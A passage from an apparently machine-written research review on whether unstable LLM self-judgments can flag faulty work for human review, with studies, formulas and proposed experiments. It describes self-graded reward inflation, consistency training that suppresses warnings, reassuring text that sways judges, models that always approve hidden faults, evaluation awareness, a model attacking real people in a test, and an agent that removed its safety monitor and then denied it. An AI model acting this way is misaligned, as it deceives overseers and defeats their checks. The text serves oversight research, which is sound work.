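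Their labelling system also comes close to using disagreement to trigger human review. It collects several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof gets their score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets full marks. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert. The trigger is therefore disagreement that remains after the meta-verifier has checked the reasons, which is a stricter test than a changed verdict.

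Other methods train models on what happens after a critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards critiques of code that lead to programs that run correctly. *Critique-RL* (2025) first rewards a critic for telling right answers from wrong ones, then for feedback that helps fix errors. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model on how its answers change under critique. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy after critique from 38.2% to 51.5%, while four other training methods reached between 39% and 42%.

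### What a reviewer can do with each

A critique gives the reviewer a place to look and a reason to test, while a changed verdict only suggests that something may be wrong somewhere. Trębacz and colleagues have a formula for when a reported fault is worth showing to a person, and it makes the difference concrete. If $P$ is the chance that the report is correct, $S$ the cost it saves when correct, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the harm from a false alarm, the expected benefit is

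$$PS - V - (1-P)F.$$

This is positive when

$$P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking the function named in a critique takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another five. The critique is then worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. A changed verdict doesn't say where the bug is, so the reviewer has to read the whole patch. If that takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 69%. A full reading may turn up other bugs, but a vague warning generally has to be correct more often to justify the extra work.

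Many models raise a lot of false alarms when asked for a critique. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written in Verilog. Each of the 114 designs came in a working and a buggy version, none written by the reviewing models. The models wrongly rejected working designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. At those average rates, if one design in ten were buggy, only about 31% of the rejected designs would have a bug. For Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the best reviewers, the figure would be 86%.

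Precision can be much worse on harder material. *SPOT* is a set of 91 errors in published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), no model tested on it found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported were among the 91. In *PRISM* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of research papers, at least 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system and 16.2% of those reported by another were invented.

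An invented fault can look as precise as a real one. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a critic cited an exact formula for the number of bishops that fit on a chessboard under certain rules. The formula gave 42, but the answer was 38. People don't reliably catch such mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the assessments. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments.

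A correct verdict can also come with a false reason. Mahmud found that 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy and correctly explained only 41%. A reviewer who checks the stated fault and finds nothing there might clear a broken design. A warning with no explanation avoids this risk because it doesn't direct the reviewer to the wrong place.

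The critique should come before the verdict. When Mahmud asked for the verdict first, models contradicted themselves in 15 replies. In one, the model called a circuit correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function, so a program that read only the verdict would have passed the circuit. Putting the reason first fixed all 15 cases. Combined with an instruction to trace the logic, it raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 points. Some errors that a second judgment might catch can therefore be avoided within a single reply.

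### Comparing two critiques

Two critiques can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose one critique of a patch lists a crash and a missing test, and another lists the same crash and a slow loop. Both reject the patch, so the verdict doesn't flip, but they share only one of the three faults, an overlap of 1/3 by Song's measure. Before calculating the overlap, a person or another model has to decide which descriptions refer to the same fault.

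Low overlap between two critiques doesn't necessarily mean the output is bad. Critics may invent different faults each time they read a working patch, but report the same crash each time they read a broken one. A fault that appears in both critiques would then be a better reason for review than a fault that appears in only one.

Data from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) allow a rough test of this with verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote scientific code, and GPT-5.6 Terra read it eight times, with the option to block it each time. The table shows the average rates when the prompt asked about one step of the program.

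| Result | Defective code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked on a single reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Blocked at least once in eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Passed one reading, blocked on another | 11.1% | 16.2% |

The last row is the difference between the other two. A block on a single reading multiplied the odds of a defect by 3.1. Among code that had passed one reading, at least one of the other seven readings blocked 29% of the defective pieces and 20% of the correct ones, so a later block multiplied the odds by only 1.4. Code with this changed verdict was still less likely to be defective than the average piece, because it had already passed once. A changed verdict was therefore a weaker warning than a block on a single reading. Some of the defect labels may be wrong, since experts have found contradictory instructions and faulty tests in the benchmark the code came from.

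The overlap between two critics can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain, by a method biologists use to count animals. If the critics find $n_A$ and $n_B$ real faults and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_A n_B/m$. In Song's comparison of reviewers, a Claude Opus 4.6 review found 56 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 errors appearing in both. The estimated total is therefore about 102. The two reviews together had found 85, which would leave about 17, but there were actually 150 errors, so 65 remained. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the critics work independently. Real critics tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, so a high overlap can make a review look far more complete than it is.

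### Checking until the verdict settles

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification*, had models repeatedly check their own critiques. Each model acts as a verifier, reading a worked solution to a math problem and identifying the first wrong step or reporting that there is none. The solutions come from existing datasets, so the verifiers are generally judging work they didn't produce.

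The algorithm starts five verifiers separately, all running the same model. In the next round, each receives its own previous answer and reasoning, but not the others', and checks the solution again. The prompt presents the earlier answer as the work of a "first verifier" that may have made mistakes. This may reduce the model's tendency to stick with an earlier answer it can see, since Kumaran and colleagues found that this tendency disappeared when a model was told that another model had given the answer.

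After each round $t$, the program finds the most common answer, $\bar{\ell}_t$, and the share of verifiers that gave it, $p_t$. It stops when, over three consecutive rounds,

$$\bar{\ell}_{t-2}=\bar{\ell}_{t-1}=\bar{\ell}_t \quad\text{and}\quad p_{t-2}\le p_{t-1}\le p_t.$$

The majority answer must stay the same, and its support must grow or hold steady. If this never happens, the program returns the majority answer from round ten. Here is an invented run in which the verifiers settle on step 2.

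| Round | First wrong step, according to each verifier | Majority answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, none, 4, 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 100% |

Guo and colleagues compared this with a single verdict, a majority vote of five, and a debate in which the five verifiers read one another's answers before answering again. The table shows results on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked any errors. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

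| Model | Single verdict | Majority vote | Debate | Temporal Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |

Temporal Consistency won with every model, but it used 15 to 50 calls, compared with five for the vote and ten for the debate. This matters because in a test by Huang and colleagues, debate beat a majority vote over three answers but lost, 83.0% to 88.2%, when each method used nine responses. A vote over 15 to 50 verdicts would have been a fairer comparison. The gains for GPT-4o are also much smaller than those for the weakest models.

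Like treating a changed verdict as a warning, the algorithm relies on the idea that a correct verdict is more likely to survive repeated checking. But the algorithm is designed to settle on an answer, and its output omits how the verifiers reached it. Five verifiers that named step 2 in every round would produce the same output as the five in the example. A team could keep the number of rounds, the initial split and the number of changed answers, and send slow or divided cases to a person. The main results measure only the accuracy of the final answer, so they don't show whether those cases contain more errors.

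### When to ask another model

If a model keeps making the same mistake, it may be better to use the extra call on a different model. Song tested this on the 30 Korean-language items from the earlier fresh-context experiment. The Claude records from that experiment can't be checked against raw output. For each review in this table, the reviewing model started with a fresh context and was given only the finished item.

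| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

A Claude review plus a GPT-5.4 review found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews (p = 0.006 after adjustment). But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Of the 145 errors available for all pairs, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit may therefore have come largely from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The mixed pair's 56.7% was also the best result for any mixed pair, and results in other runs were as low as 44.7%.

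A weaker outside model didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0% to 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh context. A third reviewer added only 1.3 percentage points to the share of errors found. The best reviewer seemed to depend on the material. With the same prompt, Claude scored higher on code (40.7% vs. 29.8% for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 scored higher on documents (40.7% vs. 24.5% for Claude). Song didn't test these differences for significance.

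In Dong's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 also reviewed the scientific code it had written, which is a closer test of self-judgment. Over eight readings, it blocked about 26% of the defective pieces and 18% of the correct ones. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 62% of the defective pieces and 20% of the correct ones. The outside model caught more than twice as many defects with nearly the same rate of false alarms, though it is also newer and probably more capable.

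Such comparisons can mislead if the reviewers have different standards for rejecting work. In Dong's test on general-purpose code, a stronger Claude model blocked only 3.6% of Haiku's defective programs in eight readings, while GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 30.0%. When Dong counted every reported fault, including those the reviewer considered too minor to justify blocking the program, the Claude model flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%, but the Claude model also flagged more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). A team should therefore compare reviewers at the same review budget before deciding that one misses more.

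Different models may also raise more of the same criticisms than different people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2's reviews scored higher than the best human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, but the AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than the human reviews did.

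Sometimes changing the judge model won't help because the judge lacks information. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost, although one of them did. A judge given only the reply approved it in three separate runs, but caught the error when it was also given the passages. In a wider test on similar answers, a mid-priced judge with the source text scored an F1 of 0.336, while the most capable judge without it scored 0.217.

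Before seeking a second opinion, a team should therefore give the judge all the requirements the output had to meet, such as the original request, along with the relevant files and any test results. It can then compare candidate reviewers on its own past work and use the best one, even if that means asking the same model twice. A different model is the better choice when it is about as accurate as the first, especially if the first tends to give the same verdict each time. In Mahmud's test of three commercial models, 93% to 94% of designs got the same verdict in all five runs, and voting over the five didn't improve accuracy, so the extra runs added little information.

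## Does the signal survive training pressure, attack or a model with something to hide?

Most of the models in these experiments had no incentive to approve their own work. That would change if training rewarded approval, if an outsider wrote text to sway the judge, or if the model had a fault to hide. Two judgments of the same output could then agree regardless of its quality. No published study seems to have measured how well instability works as a warning under any of these conditions.

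### When the model's grade is its reward

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is the model's own grade, the model can raise it by doing better work or by grading more leniently, and lenient grading is usually easier. Raising a reward by manipulating how it is measured is called wireheading, and Africa and Ting (2025) studied this form of it in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

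Their proof that wireheading pays is short. Suppose that the top grade of 1 is always available, and that honest grades earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Let $Q$ be the total reward the model can expect if it makes a given choice now and the best choices afterwards. Then

$$Q(\text{top grade}) - Q(\text{honest grade}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

A top grade brings a higher immediate reward and doesn't reduce later rewards, so the best policy is to give one every time, even for nonsense. The proof doesn't show that training would find this policy.

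Africa and Ting tested that on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were classifying movie reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds on 100 examples. In the control condition, an external score set the reward and the models didn't grade themselves. In the "Selfgrade" condition, each model wrote an answer, graded it and received the grade as its reward. In the "Honest" condition, the models also graded their answers, but the external score set the reward.

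When Llama's grades on its summaries set its reward, they rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. In the Selfgrade condition, this gap reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for movie reviews. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did when it got 75% of the arithmetic right.

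Ignoring the grades helped only partly. Inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and movie reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Some of it may reflect the scale, because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary can score low on it. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence of the reward's effect, although part of it probably came from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

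The Honest condition also did not reward accurate grades. Separating the grade from the reward removes a reason to inflate the grade, but a model can still grade inaccurately.

Africa and Ting didn't ask for a second grade, so they have no direct result on instability. But near-perfect grades limit how often verdicts can change. If a model passes 95% of its outputs on average, two independent verdicts can disagree on at most 9.5% of them ($2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$). Even if half of the outputs were wrong and every disagreement fell on a wrong one, at least four in five errors would get the same verdict both times.

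These were small models and simple tasks, and a frontier model might inflate its grades less, or do it less obviously. Lenient grades also don't prove that training rewarded leniency, because self-attribution bias produces a similar failure without that incentive.

### Training for agreement

Rewarding a model for consistency sounds much safer than letting it set its own reward, and a popular method already rewards consistent answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses, a program samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that match the majority. The method needs no answer key, so developers can use it on problems that nobody has solved.

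Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found in *CoRE* that the method raised scores by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Their refinement, which also accounts for how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was, raised them by 21.7 points. A model whose most common answer is usually right gains from giving that answer more often.

But the reward is the same when the most common answer is wrong. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as this training continues, even if that answer is wrong. When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance can decide between them, because the reward depends on which answers the program happens to sample. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race that one answer can win early in training.

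Experiments show that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can raise agreement without making its answers more accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on held-out problems first improved, then collapsed just as the reward for agreement jumped. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority voting with true labels when training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a mathematics competition. Agreement among the samples rose much faster with voting, but accuracy didn't benefit. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a model that earned the full reward while answering 0 to different problems.

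Results also depend on the model. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models already strong in mathematics and science could still improve when the reward came from their own outputs, while Llama models generally failed to. A developer therefore can't assume a method that improved one model will be harmless for another.

All of these experiments rewarded agreement between answers. Consistency-based training has reached judges too, with *ConsistRM* (2026) applying it to reward models, which score outputs during training. For a model that judges its own finished work, the likely effect is easy to work out. If a patch passes with probability $p$ and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever two independent verdicts match, the expected reward is

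$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Its slope is $4p-2$, so training pushes $p$ up when it is above 0.5 and down when it is below. The table shows the result this would have for 1,000 invented patches if training acted on each patch separately.

| Patches | Number | Chance of a pass before | Chance of a pass after | Verdicts differ before | Verdicts differ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken but convincing | 120 | 70% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
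| Plainly broken | 80 | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Working | 800 | 95% | 100% | 9.5% | 0% |

The patches are the same as before, and 200 of them are still broken. An ordinary accuracy test would show an improvement, because a single verdict is now wrong for 120 patches instead of an average of 140. But a team that reviewed every patch with at least one fail in two verdicts would find only 80 of the broken ones, down from about 138 before training. It would also review about 78 fewer working patches, so it might well be pleased with the change.

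In effect, this training builds a majority vote into the model and removes the disagreement. The result could also be worse than the table suggests. A model that approves everything always agrees with itself, so training could teach the model to do that, and all 200 broken patches would pass. This shortcut could be easier to learn than the answer 0 was, because there are only two possible verdicts.

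Some remedies developed for answer training may also work for verdicts. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward draws on a second view of the data and doesn't come directly from the current model. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* studies a bonus for rare answers in GRPO, an algorithm that divides rewards by a measure of their spread within each group. A fixed bonus prevents collapse if the developer adds it before the division, but not after. Neither remedy was meant to preserve disagreement as a warning, and a bonus for rare verdicts could simply add noise.

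A team could also keep a copy of the model from before the agreement training and use it for both judgments. That copy would be judging a later version's outputs instead of its own, but the training would not have suppressed its flips. Whichever judge the team uses, it should compare the change in flips with the change in errors on a labelled set. If the flip rate falls from 15% to 2% but the output error rate falls only from 20% to 19%, most of the new stability does not come from better work.

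### Text that sways both judgments

A judge reads everything in the output, including any text that argues for a particular verdict. An outsider might have supplied that text in a document the model used. The model may also have written it innocently, for instance as a code comment that says a difficult case is covered when it isn't.

Reassuring text in an output can push both judgments the same way, because the model reads the output each time. Suppose a broken patch would normally pass 60% of the time, and a reassuring comment raises this to 98%. Two independent verdicts would then differ about 4% of the time instead of 48%. Judging the patch in a fresh context wouldn't help, because the comment is part of the patch.

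A fresh context does exclude text elsewhere in the conversation. If a user or a retrieved document has pushed the first verdict towards approval, a lower score in a fresh context may reveal that. This protection disappears if the program copies the earlier discussion into the new prompt or lets someone argue with the new judge. *Jagged Judges* showed how readily models change their verdicts under sustained argument.

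Outsiders can also cause too many changed verdicts. In the earlier example with 200 broken patches among 1,000, the second judgment changed on 80 broken patches and 80 working ones. A team that read 100 of those at random would find about 50 broken patches. Suppose someone then submits requests that produce another 600 outputs, all harmless but so borderline that each has an even chance of passing each time it is judged. About 300 of them would get two different verdicts. The team would then find only about 17 broken patches in 100 reviews, and might start to ignore the warnings.

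The flood of false alarms is easier to notice than text that makes bad work look good. The flip rate rises suddenly, and the team may be able to trace the rise to one source of requests. Text that makes bad work look good lowers the flip rate, which a team could mistake for an improvement in the model.

One partial check is to judge the code again without its comments and explanations. If a patch passes only when they are included, a reviewer should ask whether the code supports their claims. The judge has seen two different texts, so a changed verdict isn't instability in the strict sense. Good comments can contain information that a judge needs, so some sound patches will fail without them.

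### A model that always approves

A model with something to hide could defeat the signal by always approving outputs of a certain kind. Every verdict on them would be a pass, so the variance would be zero. The model wouldn't have to remember its earlier verdicts or make up a complicated story.

Even a few such outputs would matter, although they might barely affect the usual statistics. Let $a$ be the flip rate on honest mistakes, $b$ the flip rate on right outputs, and $s$ the share of errors that the model always approves. A changed verdict then multiplies the odds of an error by

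$$\frac{(1-s)a}{b}.$$

Suppose the model changes its verdict on 40% of its honest mistakes, 10% of its correct outputs and none of the errors it is hiding. The multiplier is then 4 if all errors are honest mistakes, 2 if half are, and 1 if only a quarter are. If fewer than a quarter are, a changed verdict is a sign that the output is right. But if the model is hiding just two of 200 errors, the multiplier barely falls, to 3.96, even though the signal misses both hidden errors, which may be the ones the team most needed to find.

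Whether the rule survives in a fresh context depends on where it comes from. If the model formed a plan to approve the patch during the conversation, a fresh copy would judge the patch without knowing about the plan. But if training produced a tendency to approve such patches, the tendency is in the parameters and applies in every conversation.

Hiding who wrote the work could still expose a learned rule if the rule covers only the model's own outputs. The model might approve a faulty patch in the conversation where it wrote the patch, then reject it when the prompt gives no hint of who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author made little difference in a fresh context, but their models weren't trying to protect anything.

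A flip could also appear because the judge no longer sees a cover story. Suppose an agent deletes a security check and explains in the conversation that another service now performs it. A judge that gets only the patch has no reason to accept the deletion and may fail the patch. An honest agent with a true explanation would get the same result, so this kind of flip will produce false alarms. It is still useful to review because a person can find out whether the other service exists.

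### Recognising the work or the test

A capable model may recognise its own work even when authorship is hidden. It could recognise its coding style, or the fault, if it is one the model would have chosen itself. Two copies with the same parameters may also reach the same decision even if they can't communicate. Hiding authorship makes coordination harder, but a team can't be sure that the hiding has worked.

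A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

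A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

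If a model treats both requests for a judgment as tests and behaves the same way in each, its awareness of being tested adds no instability. If it treats only the fresh request as a test and becomes stricter there, its verdict may change and the faulty patch gets a warning. That would last only until the model started to treat the original request as a test too. A prompt that contains only a patch and a rating scale looks a lot like an evaluation, so teams should probably make the fresh request resemble ordinary review work.

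Some evidence suggests that a direct question can bring out a judgment that conflicts with a model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

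This case comes closest to an informative change across contexts, but it compares an action with a judgment, whereas instability compares two judgments. It suggests that asking a model a plain question outside the task can be worthwhile even when the model acts badly within it. It doesn't show that the model would have condemned its own finished attack, or that its answers would have differed from one another.

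### A false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had given a false account of its actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent was moving a program to a new set-up, removed its safety monitor to match a reference version, and then told the user that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent was running on GPT-6 Astra.

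The agent had considered whether to keep the monitor, and read routine coding instructions as permission to remove it. That makes the removal less likely to have been a slip, but it doesn't establish that the denial was deliberate. OpenAI says the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, and that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

The case shows that a second judgment might achieve little if the judge sees the wrong material. A fresh judge that received only the finished program could easily approve it, because nothing in the program would show that a monitor was missing. The judge would also need the earlier version or a list of the changes. A simple script could have used that list to show that the denial was false, without using a model.

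### A second report with a different incentive

A model usually has the same incentives each time it judges its own work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change that by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession", a separate report that follows its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

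During training, the main answer gets one reward, and a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut can't lower the answer's reward and can raise the confession's. This is a stronger remedy than Africa and Ting's Honest condition, which removed the reward for high grades but didn't add one for accurate grades.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

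In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained both the answers and the confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers got worse while the judge scored them higher. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model almost always confessed when it had failed to follow its instructions. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. That is an assumption about the models of the time, and it might not hold for a model that is better at inventing a coherent story.

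According to OpenAI, nearly all of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions and repeated judgments could therefore complement each other. A model can confess to a shortcut it knows it took, and repeated judgments may pick up a mistake the model notices on only some readings. Neither is likely to catch a mistake the model never notices.

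A confession that contradicts the main answer is also easier to interpret than an ordinary flip. If the model reports that a patch passes every test and then confesses that it wrote special code for those tests, a reviewer knows what to check. As with a fresh verdict, though, the admission matters more than the contradiction, because a patch with a confessed shortcut needs review even if the main answer contained no false claim.

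Confessions haven't solved the strategic problem either. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept with limited training. Africa and Ting warn that even when grades don't affect its reward, a model aware of its situation might inflate them for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company deploys it. The same could apply to confessions.

### How to test the signal on strategic models

No published study seems to have tested whether unstable self-judgments expose a model that is misreporting on purpose. A reasonable experiment would use coding tasks with hidden tests and compare the signal's AUROC on three groups of broken patches.

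The first group would contain honest mistakes by an ordinary model. For the second, the researchers would train a copy of that model with its own approval as the reward, and a control copy that grades itself but gets its reward from the hidden tests. For the third, they would give the model a patch with a known fault and tell it to defend the patch whenever asked.

The AUROC of a bare flip is $0.5 + (a-b)/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are again the flip rates on broken and working patches. These rates are invented to show one way the results could turn out.

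| Broken patches | Flips, broken | Flips, working | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 40% | 10% | 0.65 |
| From a model rewarded for self-approval | 5% | 2% | 0.515 |
| That the model was instructed to defend | 0% | 10% | 0.45 |

In the last row, ranking by flips is worse than chance because the model still changes its verdict on some working patches. If it had instructions to defend those too, no verdicts would flip and the AUROC would be 0.5. The result therefore depends on the choice of working patches, and the researchers should report both versions. With 200 broken and 200 working patches in each group, the 95% margin of error for the first row would be about 0.04, small enough to distinguish 0.65 from 0.5.

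Where the instruction appears is just as important. If it appears only in the original conversation, a judge in a fresh context has no access to it and simply reviews a faulty patch. This setup would fairly imitate a plan the model made during the task. To imitate a learned rule, the researchers would have to train the model to defend certain patches without any instruction in the prompt.

The model should judge each patch several times in the original conversation, in a fresh context that names the author, and in a fresh context that doesn't. In separate conversations, the researchers could ask the model who wrote the patch and whether the request looks like a test. If flips appear only when the model fails to recognise its own work, the signal will probably weaken as models get better at recognising theirs. The study should also rank the patches by the fresh verdicts alone, since these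 might expose a patch the model defended in the original conversation just as well as comparing the two sets of verdicts would.

A model told to defend a patch may behave differently from one that has its own reason to hide a fault. The instructed model could be clumsier, or defend the patch more rigidly. If the signal fails on instructed models, a team has good reason not to rely on it against strategic ones, but even a signal that succeeds might miss a more capable model with a better cover story.

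## How should unstable judgments be used to send work to human reviewers?

Unstable judgments are most useful as one input to a score that ranks outputs for review. A team should set the cut-off on that score using its own labelled outputs, and keep checking a sample of the outputs that the score doesn't flag. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from models that judged or classified material they hadn't written.

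### The procedure

1. Collect several hundred outputs that the model has recently produced in real use. Find out which are wrong by running tests or by asking people who haven't seen the model's verdicts. A fixed set from elsewhere would make the self-judge look better than it is.
2. Run the normal judging prompt at least twice on every output to measure the noise floor.
3. Choose one second judgment that gives no hint of the desired answer. For most teams this means asking the same question, with the same rubric, in a fresh context that doesn't contain the first verdict.
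4. Combine the verdicts and the disagreement between them into one score.
5. Set a threshold on the score that fits the review budget.
6. Have people check a random sample of the outputs below the threshold.
7. Repeat all of this whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Measuring the noise floor still matters with recent models. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three models each graded the same 100 answers to finance and law tasks four times. The total score changed at least once on 24% of the answers with GPT-6 Astra, 38% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Each total combines verdicts on many criteria, so a single changed verdict can alter it. A team that sent every answer with a changed total to a human reviewer could be reviewing more than half of its work.

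### Scoring the verdicts and the change together

One simple way to combine two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, is logistic regression, which estimates the chance $p$ that an output is wrong:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1s_1+\beta_2s_2+\beta_3|s_1-s_2|.$$

The program fits the four coefficients to part of the labelled set, and the team tests the ranking on the rest. If leaving out the last term doesn't make the ranking worse, the size of the change adds no useful information to the ranking beyond the two scores. This will always happen if the first score is always the higher one, because the size of the change is then $s_1-s_2$.

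A flip alone can be a worse signal than a single judgment. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had four open-weight judges choose the better of two responses, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking wrong verdicts across 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability from one judgment | 0.725 |
| Whether the two verdicts agree | 0.703 |
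| Average probability from both orders | 0.750 |

Agreement did not beat the single probability in any of the 12 combinations, while the averaged probability beat it in all 12. Two verdicts can match even when the judge was nearly undecided both times, and a yes-or-no measure of agreement discards that uncertainty. A team without access to token probabilities can keep more of this information by asking the judge for scores from 1 to 10 instead of pass-or-fail verdicts.

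### Average, discard or escalate

Sending an unstable judgment to a person is only one option. A program can also average repeated judgments or discard them.

Averaging repeated judgments is suitable when errors are mostly random and no single verdict matters much, such as when estimating how many patches work overall. It may improve individual verdicts only slightly. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, a single LLM judgment agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average, while the majority vote of nine judgments agreed on about 91%. Averaging also does not remove consistent biases.

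Yin and colleagues show when discarding can help. They trained models on open-ended tasks with a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A separate judge model marked each of 16 answers five times on every criterion. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between answers in their chance of passing a criterion, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer, the reliability of the mean of $K$ verdicts is

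$$\rho_K=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}.$$

A reliability of 0.5 means that real differences between answers account for half of the variation in the mean verdicts. The program generally dropped a criterion from the reward for that prompt if the estimated probability that its reliability reached 0.5 was below 55%. It kept criteria with very high weights and those for which it had too little evidence.

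On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a small Qwen3 model trained this way scored 49.7%, compared with 46.2% when the program averaged the verdicts and kept every criterion. Dropping a similar share of criteria at random reduced the score to 43.1%. Raising the required probability from 55% to 70% reduced it to 44.6%, because the program threw away too many useful criteria.

Discarding an unstable judgment works in training because the other criteria still score the answer. But if a team discards its only verdict on a finished patch, it still has to decide whether to use the patch. Sending the patch to a human reviewer is then safer, at least where an error would be serious.

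Yin and colleagues found that making their judge less random, by having it always pick the most probable token, made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### How "Trust or Escalate" sets a threshold

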